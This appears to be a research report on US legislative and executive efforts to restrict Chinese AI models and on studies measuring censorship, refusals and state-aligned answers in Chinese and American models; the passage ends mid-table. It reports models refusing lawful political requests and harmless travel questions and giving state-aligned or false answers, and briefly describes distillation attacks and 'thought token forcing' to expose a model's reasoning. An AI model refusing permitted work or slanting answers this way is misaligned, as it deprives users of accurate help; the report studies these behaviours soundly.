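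Distillation leaves more room for argument. If a university trains a new model on the answers of the Ohio start-up's model, the new model contains no DeepSeek weights and was never trained on DeepSeek's answers. The university could point out that the bill bans derivatives of the named developers' AI but does not separately ban derivatives of those derivatives. The government could reply that the Ohio model got all its abilities from V4 and passed some of them on. The text supports either reading, but the government's case is weaker than with fine-tuning because the government has to show how much of V4 remains after two rounds of distillation.

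Merged models are also hard to classify, because the bill lists merging as a form of derivation but gives no method for deciding when one parent model is material. If a developer averages the weights of ten models and one of them is Qwen, Qwen contributes to nearly every weight in the result. Its share of the average is 10 percent, but its effect on the merged model's behaviour could be much larger or smaller.

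### When an American firm becomes a covered company

Section 1651 would also cover more companies. The current definition covers companies that have ties to a covered nation or appear on a US list. The amendment would add any entity that "produces or provides" derivatives of such a company's models, with no exemption for American firms.

Cursor and Harvey would both qualify because Cursor's Composer 2 and Harvey's Tenet are built on Kimi models. The word "provides" extends the definition to companies that only offer someone else's derivative model. Microsoft would also qualify if it sold access to a fine-tuned DeepSeek V4 on Azure.

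A cloud company that offers Qwen exactly as Alibaba released it might fall outside the class, because an exact copy is arguably the same model and not a derivative of "another" one. If the company quantized Qwen to save memory, as hosts commonly do, that would bring the company into the class. The automatic ban would still cover the unaltered model, so a defence office could not use Qwen in either case.

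A covered company's other products might also be affected, because the mandatory guidance concerns the AI of covered companies and the new definition applies to the whole firm. If Cursor built a separate model on an entirely American base, that model could still come under review because of Composer 2. The Secretary would probably not find that everything Microsoft sells threatens national security, and the guidance would exclude nothing without such a finding. But Microsoft would be relying on his judgement, because the definition gives it no protection.

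The bill could avoid this problem by keeping derivatives under the automatic ban but limiting the definition of a covered company to firms with ties to a covered nation. The department would then exclude Composer 2 because of its lineage without having to treat Cursor as a Chinese company.

### Bills that go beyond defence

The No Adversarial AI Act, which Republicans and Democrats introduced in both chambers of Congress in June 2025, would apply to the whole executive branch. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency purchasing body, would publish a list of AI developed by foreign adversaries. Agencies could not buy or use anything on the list, except for purposes such as research, counterterrorism and mission-critical work. The council already reviews suppliers under a 2018 law, which the Department of Homeland Security used to issue an order against DeepSeek. For civilian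 agencies, the act would therefore mainly add coverage of other Chinese developers and a list that officials had to keep current.

A company could leave the list by showing that a foreign adversary does not control it. This would help a firm that officials listed by mistake, but not DeepSeek, even if independent testers found its model safer than every American competitor, because removal would depend on who the developer is. For an American fine-tune of a Chinese model, the outcome would again depend on who counts as the developer.

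Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act is much harsher. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on 29 January 2025. It would prohibit anyone from importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China. It would also prohibit exports of AI technology to China, joint research with Chinese institutions and American investment in Chinese AI. Because the bill applies the penalties of export-control law, a person who deliberately broke the import ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

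An import ban suits physical goods better than model weights. If an American student downloads Qwen from a server in Shanghai, the file clearly crosses a border, but she could get the same model without crossing one by using a server in Virginia that already held a copy. A prosecutor could argue that whoever first brought the file to Virginia imported it, but that may have happened years before the ban. The bill could therefore punish people who obtain new Chinese models while leaving the many copies already in the United States in use.

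A 2025 Senate amendment would instead have required companies to certify the sources of their training data, giving the data's origin more weight than the developer's nationality. A company that trained its own model could check its records, but much of its text would come from web pages with no clear nationality. A company that fine-tuned someone else's open weights would usually have to certify data it had never seen, so the requirement would be hard to meet even for products built on American open-weight models.

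H.R. 8283, a House bill, addresses Chinese companies' distillation of American models. Like section 1651, it rests on the idea that a student model takes something valuable from its teacher, but it targets the copying of American technology rather than American companies' use of Chinese models. If Congress enacted both proposals, a Chinese model distilled from an American one would count as evidence of theft and would still be Chinese for defence purchasing, because only Chinese ancestors matter under section 1651.

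Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors can introduce it again. That leaves only weeks to pass even the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which was introduced in October 2026. The bills' provisions could also become law through the defence act, since congressional leaders often add other measures to it late in the year. The existing DeepSeek ban became law as part of an earlier defence act.

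### What the administration drafted and dropped

Parts of the Trump administration have tried to restrict private use of Chinese models without waiting for Congress. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published in July 2026, describes four measures that officials considered. It relies on unnamed sources, including two close to the administration, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios' questions.

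In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List. A listing restricts exports to a company, not the use of its model weights, so Axios overstates the legal effect when it reports that this would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". A listing could still drive away American customers, because lawyers and investors tend to avoid listed companies even where the law allows some dealings with them.

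The department also circulated draft rules in the summer of 2025 that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-source models. These were most likely the powers that a 2019 executive order gave it over foreign adversaries' information technology. Commerce used them in 2024 to prohibit the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Of the four measures, this one could have come closest to a general ban, because unlike a procurement rule, it could bind a bank or a supermarket that has no government contracts.

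A third idea, an executive order, would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. A host can isolate a model from the internet, limit what it may do and monitor its behaviour, but nobody can guarantee that a large model contains no hidden flaw. Many hosts would probably have withdrawn the models to avoid an unlimited risk. A rule that made every host liable for failing to take reasonable precautions would have been easier to meet, and officials could have applied it to American models too.

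The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office also considered a public advisory about threats from Chinese laboratories. The advisory would not have bound private companies but could have influenced them. If a hospital's model later leaked patient records, its lawyers would have to explain why the hospital had ignored a warning from the National Security Agency.

According to Axios, officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation killed all four efforts. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said that those laboratories or their allies bring the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. OpenAI and Anthropic would certainly gain if cheap Chinese competitors disappeared. That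 is a reason to examine their security claims closely, but it does not make those claims false. Sacks also has a long-standing position in this argument.

By July 2026 the balance inside the administration had shifted toward restrictions. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had opposed them, had left, and Moonshot's newest Kimi model had performed nearly as well as the best American systems. Axios' sources still expected gradual pressure more than a single ban. One pointed to procurement rules, threats of Entity List action and public campaigns against American companies that use Chinese models. Another described a push to publicise possible backdoors and encourage American open-source developers.

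Events since then have mostly followed that pattern. The Department of Homeland Security's July order against DeepSeek did not restrict private use, and the Entity List additions have not been made. The administration held back DeepSeek's listing to avoid friction with Beijing, whereas concern for innovation had stopped the 2025 proposals. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither listed Chinese open-weight developers over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it.

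American companies have adopted technical defences. Anthropic reported in October that distillers had sent large volumes of requests to its Claude models to extract their reasoning. As Zhou describes, the company responded with measures that included preventing users from altering earlier parts of a conversation. These defences make American models harder to copy, but they do not affect whether American companies can run Chinese models.

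The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) set out a broader programme in a joint report on Chinese models in November. The foreword compares the models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay to have it removed. The comparison helps explain why warnings alone may fail, but a model that a company calls through a standard interface can be much easier to replace than equipment on thousands of towers.

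The report finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It also acknowledges that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. Its first recommendation is to build one, and the next is headed "Know What Is Running". The others cover sharing threat information, penalties for illicit distillation, and durable rules with allies, and the report does not recommend a general ban on private use.

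## How do a state's demands get into a model?

A state can order developers to restrict what their models say. It can also influence models indirectly, by shaping the web text that developers train them on. China does both. Its orders mainly affect Chinese developers, but its state media can influence any model trained on Chinese text, including American models.

### From the Interim Measures to a test

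China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) set out the basic legal duties. Providers that serve the mainland public must "uphold the Core Socialist Values". They must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism, harms "the nation's image", or includes material such as terrorist propaganda and obscenity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, report it and correct the model, for instance through further training. Inspectors can require the provider to explain where its training data came from and how its staff labelled it.

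Those phrases are too broad for an engineer to build a model from. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, makes them measurable. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of core socialist values. The rest include discrimination, leaked trade secrets and unreliable medical information, which a safety team in California would recognize.

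The developer writes three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that could draw out any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95 percent |
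| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5 percent |

The last bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything about China. The model has to answer many of these questions in words that also pass the 90 percent test, and the safest way to do that is to give state-aligned answers.

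A model can fail many political questions and still reach the 90 percent mark. The first bank has to include only 50 questions for each of the eight core-values risks, or 400 out of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them, so a model could fail half of these and still pass if it got everything else right. The refusal test is stricter because, in a sample of 300, the model may answer no more than 15 questions that it should have refused.

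The standard is formally a recommendation, and the refusal thresholds appear in an appendix labelled "for reference". But the standard's introduction says it supports the regulator's filing procedure, so a developer that wants approval has good reason to meet the thresholds. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, is unsure how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

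### Filing and inspection

The required filings go to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two filings for a generative AI product, one for its algorithms with the central office and one for the service with the provincial office.

According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the generative AI filing by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months. Another 955 applications had only registered with local offices, a procedure for products that call an already filed model through its programming interface. The main text of the 2025 standard omits the 2024 rule about building only on registered base models, but the local procedure still requires a filed model.

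In January 2026, Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial Application Scale* counted 201 registered models in the city. Developers had made 109 of them by fine-tuning other registered models. A few companies' decisions about what a base model should refuse can therefore affect many later products.

The regulator also checks models after approval. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites an account of specialised teams auditing how models respond to politically sensitive questions. It also describes a campaign from April to July 2025, during which the developer Baichuan dropped questionable data sources and tightened its rules for collecting web pages. Another company, 360, improved the software that blocks political and pornographic content. A 2026 campaign had acted against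 more than 14,000 AI products by the end of its first phase, according to a headline in *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. That figure covers all kinds of violations, many of which may have had nothing to do with politics.

### Where a developer can comply

To satisfy the same regulator, Baichuan changed its models' training data and 360 changed a filter. Developers can also meet a state's demands through post-training and hidden instructions.

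Restrictions on training text come first. Under the standard, a developer samples each source before collecting from it and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". A source can be an entire web domain, so if 6 percent of a foreign newspaper's articles broke the rules, the developer would have to leave out the whole site, including the articles that broke none. The developer then filters the collected text using methods such as keywords, classification software and manual checks. The standard's keyword list has at least 10,000 entries, and developers update it weekly. A model trained only on the remaining text may have no information about a censored event to withhold.

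In post-training, the developer can teach refusals and approved answers directly. The standard requires at least one reviewer to approve every training example written for safety. It also suggests using the bank of risky questions to improve the model before testing it again, which comes close to training the model on its own test.

China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) may show what such training produces. Its researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen3 about China's international reputation and used a technique called "thought token forcing" to expose the model's written reasoning. The reasoning contained a list of instructions, beginning with one to keep the answer positive and constructive. The list could have come from an operator's hidden instructions, or the model could have generated it after training on similar examples. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to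 what caused its answer.

A model's operator can add hidden instructions, usually called a system prompt, to each conversation. The instructions might be to describe Taiwan as part of China, for example, and the operator can change them in minutes without retraining the model.

Filters are separate programs that check a user's request before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user. The standard requires providers to screen what users type and to take measures such as suspending service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited material. Some blocked requests never reach the model. Alibaba Cloud's documentation lists an error code that customers receive instead of an answer when a request fails its content inspection. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), a Taiwanese legislator's test of 17 models, also treats error codes as a sign of filtering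 outside the model.

Filters on a model's answers can be easier to see. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw it start to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete the text and suggest talking about something else. The model had already written the deleted text, so something outside the model must have removed it.

### What travels with the weights

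| Where the restriction is | What happens when someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Training text | Its effects travel, including gaps in what the model knows |
| Post-training | Its effects travel |
| Hidden instructions | They stay with the operator; if the developer packages default instructions with the weights, the user can delete them |
| Filters around a hosted service | They stay on the servers |

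The standard gives developers a reason to put restrictions in the weights. Its 90 percent requirement applies to model-generated content, which it defines as what the model directly outputs, before any other processing. A developer that relied entirely on a filter to clean up bad answers would therefore fail. Hidden instructions might still help a developer pass, because they change what the model writes. The standard doesn't specify whether testers should remove them.

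For models that run on phones, the standard requires a security module that checks generated content against keyword lists. The module runs on the user's own device but is still separate from the weights, so someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get it.

Chinese law does not require a developer to restrict weights that people run only abroad. A company could make one version for China and a less restricted one for everyone else, but it would have to train and test both, and people in China could download the less restricted one. Publishing the same weights everywhere is cheaper and politically safer.

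Evidence suggests that at least some of a state's restrictions reach the models trained there. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests identical except for the country involved. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse requests about China than requests about foreign or fictional places, and the gap appeared even among open-weight models. General caution would not explain this, because the requested activity was the same each time. The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express opinions, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. This resembles China's censorship of social media, which earlier research found was especially likely to remove posts that could bring people together.

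Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish restrictions in the weights from those in the software around them. A better test would compare the developer's hosted service with the same weights run on an independent computer, with the same settings and no hidden instructions. Any restriction that remained on the independent computer would have to be in the weights. Ko cites earlier work on DeepSeek's R1 model, where the restrictions also appeared in models distilled from it. This suggests that R1's training is a more likely source of the restrictions than a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

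### State media in everyone's training text

A developer in California gets no instructions from the Chinese regulator, but it probably trains on articles that Chinese officials wrote or approved. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in six connected studies, published in Nature as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*.

Waight and colleagues began with two collections of Chinese state media. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, one contained 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts, and the other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party. Commercial developers rarely disclose their training texts, so the researchers looked for matching passages in CulturaX, a large public dataset that developers can use for training. About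 3.1 million of its Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 percent, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate was as high as 24 percent. State media may therefore supply little of a model's Chinese training text overall but much of its text about the Communist Party.

These articles appear in a public dataset, but commercial developers may not have used them. To check, the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. Developers had evidently not removed all of the material from their training data.

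Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2, an American open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it further on different kinds of Chinese documents. After as few as 6,400 state-media documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80 percent of comparisons with the original when asked in Chinese. If the training had no effect, the figure would have been about 50 percent. Government-scripted news had the strongest effect, other state media a weaker one, and general Chinese web text the weakest, so the Chinese language alone does not explain the shift.

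*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the same researchers, gives an example. The model called China an autocratic country before the extra training and called China's socialist system a form of democracy afterwards. The researchers advise caution, because the most recent training text influences a model more than text mixed in earlier. The experiment shows the direction of state media's influence on a model, but doesn't measure how much they have influenced any commercial model.

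The evidence for commercial models comes from asking them the same questions in two languages. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time. On questions that did not concern China, the result was close to chance, so the model was not simply more positive in Chinese.

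GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but Messing, a co-author of the study, repeated the audits on current models, and every one was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. Across 38 countries, answers in the local language were more pro-government where the press was less free (the correlation with press freedom was −0.89). This does not establish the cause. Countries without a free press may also have less text online in their languages, or developers may put less work into post-training in those languages.

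Censorship can also work by removing text. Pan and Xu point out that decades of deletion have left little material on the Chinese web about subjects such as protests. Measuring what is missing from a model's training data is much harder than counting the state-media articles in it.

The indirect route does not fully explain the behaviour of Chinese models. If Chinese-language text were the main reason they refuse political questions, the same models should refuse much less often in English. Pan and Xu found that they did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The tested version of ChatGLM predates the Interim Measures and refused less often than the three later Chinese models. This is consistent with regulation having an effect, though ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which may have made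 its developers less restrictive. Pan and Xu describe their evidence as observational and do not claim that it shows regulation caused the refusals.

State-media articles praise the government but do not contain chatbot refusals. Training on them therefore explains a model's favourable wording better than its refusals, which more likely come from post-training or filters. A ban on Chinese developers would exclude the refusals they added for their regulator, but it would not address the state-media articles that American models have already been trained on.

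### American pressure through purchasing

The United States has pressured developers differently, as a customer. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In the order, Trump named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology he opposed. A vendor that breaks the resulting contract terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

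The order did not require companies to get approval before offering a model to the public, and it said the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It also allowed vendors to meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A company could therefore write special instructions for its government service and leave the public version unchanged. If maintaining one model was cheaper than maintaining two, the company could instead change the post-training for everyone, and the purchasing rule would then affect public users too.

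"Ideological neutrality" and "core socialist values" are both vague, and a company that cannot predict how officials will interpret such a phrase may restrict its model more than they want. Liu and colleagues argue that excessive caution is the safer choice for Chinese developers when they face penalties for allowing too much but not for refusing too much. China's standard partly offsets that incentive by limiting refusals of acceptable questions to 5 percent, while the American order set no numerical limit.

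## How much does origin change what models say?

Chinese models are far more likely than American ones to refuse questions about subjects Beijing censors, and more likely to repeat its official positions when they do answer. The difference is small on ordinary questions, and one comparison found none in English. Chinese models also vary so much that the developer's nationality is a poor predictor of how any single model will behave.

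### The US government's tests

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The rates behind that ratio are low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1, the newest of the three, agreed with misleading party talking points in 12 percent of its Chinese answers and 5 percent of its English ones. The American models did so in 2 to 3 percent. V3.1 was at least four times as likely as the American models to repeat a talking point in Chinese, and about twice as likely in English.

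Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, in four languages. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, it scored close to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. An American firm using Kimi to answer English-speaking customers would see much less of this agreement than a newspaper using it in Chinese.

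The score is an average over talking points, so models that behave differently can score about the same. For example, a model that accepted one talking point in four on every question would score about the same as one that accepted all of them on a quarter of the questions. CAISI had also added questions and talking points since the DeepSeek report, so Kimi's 26 percent does not mean that it is twice as bad as V3.1.

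CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". His interest in the outcome doesn't make the numbers wrong, but CAISI chose the talking points and decided which answers were misleading, so it matters whether researchers outside the government find the same gap.

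### Refusals

Pan and Xu found a much larger difference by counting refusals. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each 100 times in separate conversations. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

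The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions from the same set, where Chinese censors allow some public discussion. If the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious, they should have refused these questions about as often as the more sensitive ones.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that completely missed the essential facts. DeepSeek's rate was about 22 percent, but Baichuan and ChatGLM were at about 8 percent, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A reader who had never heard of Liu might believe this, but would at least know from a refusal that something was missing.

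Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the study's only recent comparison is between DeepSeek and GPT-4o, which refused nothing. Liu and colleagues tested newer systems: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 from China, and GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from the United States. They first compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with equally harmful requests unrelated to politics. The difference between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests.

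This result is weak. Of the 70 ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese", about a quarter would produce a difference at least as large. When Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference vanished.

The researchers' other experiment varied only the country and gave a far clearer result. All the requests were in English and concerned lawful, non-violent politics.

| Models | Refusals about China | About another country | About a fictional place |
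|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when asked about Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China. User safety may be the reason, since organising a petition there can lead to arrest, but the experiment cannot show whether it is. Setting a request in China raised refusals by 62 points among Chinese models and 23 among American ones, so about 39 points of the increase are particular to the Chinese models. The Chinese models also refused some requests about politics in other countries, while the American models refused none.

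### Answers that repeat the official story

A model can follow the official line without refusing to answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in nine open-weight models that can read images. Seven were Chinese, and the other two came from Meta and the French developer Mistral. The researchers collected 21,708 answers using 200 main images on ten political topics, along with altered images and some questions without an image.

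An answer counted as state-aligned if it advanced the Chinese government's narrative against the documented record. One model, for example, described a column of tanks on the avenue beside Tiananmen Square as a "military parade" that conveyed national pride. The Chinese models gave state-aligned answers 12.9 percent of the time, and the other two models 4.0 percent. The rates were 18.4 and 5.9 percent on the most sensitive images, and 3.5 and 0.4 percent on milder ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao.

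Some of these answers could be image-recognition errors, since the models are small and one may mistake tanks on a wide avenue for a parade. But such errors cannot explain the answers to questions that named a person or event and showed no picture. Across all nine models, 36.5 percent of those answers were state-aligned and another 25 percent were refusals.

Four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models illustrate why refusals alone are a poor measure. The share of state-aligned answers rose from 4.8 percent in the oldest model to 7.2, 21.4 and then 33.0 percent in the newest. Refusals fell from 9.0 to 5.4 and then 2.0 percent, before rising to 4.6 percent. A test that counted only refusals would therefore rate the newest model as more open than the oldest. However, the models also differ in size and design, and four are too few to establish a trend.

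The comparison between countries depends heavily on who judges the answers. In Yang and colleagues' headline figures, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the Chinese models gave state-aligned answers 3.2 times as often as the non-Chinese models. The ratio was 1.6 when GPT-5.5 judged the same answers, and also when three human experts judged a sample of 200 by majority vote. With only two non-Chinese models to compare, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant when the researchers compared whole models and corrected for the number of tests they had run.

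The experts agreed almost perfectly on which answers were refusals but much less on which were state-aligned. Both AI judges missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts called state-aligned. The true rates of state-aligned answers are therefore probably higher than the published ones, and the gap between Chinese and other models may be smaller.

### The language of the question

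In several of these studies, changing the language matters about as much as changing the model's country. The strongest example is *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers in Taiwan compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini on 1,200 questions. They took the questions from news stories but removed names, places and dates, so a story about layoffs at one factory became a question about the effects of layoffs in general.

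GPT-4o flagged any answer from R1 or o3-mini that contained even a mild trace of Chinese state propaganda. In Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, it flagged 82 of R1's 1,200 answers and 58 of o3-mini's. In Traditional Chinese, which people use in Taiwan, the counts were 29 and 19. In English it flagged one answer from R1 and two from o3-mini.

Even the difference in Simplified Chinese may be smaller than it looks. In a sample, a human annotator agreed with 80 percent of the propaganda labels GPT-4o gave R1's answers and 87 percent of those it gave o3-mini's. If those rates held for all the flagged answers, about 66 of R1's and 50 of o3-mini's would still count as propaganda. This correction doesn't account for any propaganda GPT-4o missed. OpenAI made both GPT-4o and o3-mini, and o3-mini also wrote and translated the questions, which could have favoured it.

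The models differed more clearly in their hostility to the United States. GPT-4o found it in 5 percent of R1's answers in Simplified Chinese and in none of o3-mini's in any language. R1's rate in English was 0.4 percent.

| Study and measure | Chinese models, in Chinese | Chinese models, in English | Other models, in Chinese | Other models, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechRepublic on CAISI's test of DeepSeek V3.1: misleading talking points | 12% | 5% | 2 to 3% | 2 to 3% |
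| Yang and colleagues: state-aligned answers | 18.7% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Huang and colleagues: propaganda, R1 and o3-mini | 6.8% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Each row measures something different, so numbers can only be compared within a row. In Yang and colleagues' study, a Chinese model asked in English gave state-aligned answers about as often as a foreign model asked in Chinese. Every model they tested gave such answers more often in Chinese. This fits the evidence that state media have influenced American models through Chinese training text.

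Asking a Chinese chatbot a question in English does not always produce a freer answer. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, given more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, gave almost the same replies in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Liu and colleagues found that moving a request to China raised the Chinese models' explicit refusals by 62 points in English and about 20 in Chinese.

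This is partly because the models avoid requests differently in the two languages. In Chinese, they deflected in 23 percent of their answers to political requests, either sending users to official channels or hedging so much that they gave no real help. They did so in only 2 percent of their answers in English. When Liu and colleagues counted deflections as failures to help, the gap in Chinese grew but remained smaller than the gap in English.

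### The topic

The same model can look heavily censored or nearly normal depending on the topic. Pan and Xu asked about events that China is known to suppress, and DeepSeek refused more than a third of the time. Huang and colleagues asked mostly about business, culture and daily life, and GPT-4o detected no propaganda in 93 percent of R1's answers, even in Simplified Chinese. The first result is more relevant to a newspaper that covers Chinese politics, and the second to a company that wants a model to summarise invoices.

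In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o flagged answers much more often when the subject was international relations. In Simplified Chinese, it flagged 23 percent of R1's answers and 17 percent of o3-mini's on that subject, compared with 2 percent and zero on lifestyle questions.

Models can occasionally refuse harmless questions too. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong was the cause. Such a refusal would be a product fault for a travel company, regardless of the politics behind it.

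Chinese models sometimes repeat the Chinese Communist Party's messages even when a question isn't about China. CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, asked them about human rights, opposition groups and ethnic minorities in other countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to the party's messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Sometimes the models stopped discussing the country they were asked about. The topic influenced the answers more than the country's political system or its relations with China did.

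This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that the country mattered a great deal. But they measured refusals to help with a political activity, whereas CEIAS looked for official messages in explanations. A model may have learned both to refuse help with a petition in Shanghai and to explain human rights in any country in the Chinese government's terms.

### The service or the weights

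Many of these tests cannot separate a model's behavior from the effects of the company's software around it. Pan and Xu used the models through programming interfaces, but in manual tests they also saw services shut down whole conversations, so users of the consumer apps may meet more censorship than their figures suggest. Liu and colleagues counted a block by the developer's platform as a refusal. That is sensible for describing what users experience, but it is little help in predicting how a copy of the weights would behave on an American server. The consumer chatbots in *Controlling information in the age of AI* may have had filters that caught sensitive subjects in any language, which could explain why switching to English made no difference there.

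Other tests examine the weights more directly. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on local computers, so filters on the company's servers could not have produced those results. Yang and colleagues studied only open-weight models. They also cite Naseh and others, who traced the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 to its weights as well as its hosted service.

A US agency deciding whether to run a Chinese model on its own servers should therefore give more weight to CAISI's scores and the image study than to Pan and Xu's refusal rates. None of the larger comparisons ran the same version of each model both on its original server and on another one, so they don't show how much of a hosted model's censorship would disappear if it were moved.

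### Differences between companies

Chinese developers answer to the same regulator, but their models behave very differently. In Pan and Xu's study, Baichuan's model refused six times as often as ChatGLM, though ChatGLM came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect. Liu and colleagues asked models only to classify requests by how much they involved organising other people. ByteDance's model, Doubao, refused 62 of 432 times, always on requests about organising in China, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi classified every request.

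Differences between models may partly reflect the customers each company wants. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared how favourably models described political figures. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model was relatively favourable to those associated with central planning. The researchers suggest this is because Baidu was serving the domestic market while Alibaba was seeking customers abroad.

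Models from different American companies also differ. In the same study, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. A buyer could learn something about how a model describes politicians from its country of origin, but would learn more by testing it.

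However, when Yang and colleagues asked questions in Chinese, all seven Chinese models gave state-aligned answers more often than either of the other two models, despite large differences among the seven.

### Ten questions about Taiwan

A small benchmark by Ko, the Taiwanese legislator, shows how much a test's design can affect its result. Ko asked 17 models ten questions in Traditional Chinese and English, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "What is the capital of Taiwan?" Each answer was graded pass or fail.

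| Model | Developer's country | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | United States | 5 | 6 |
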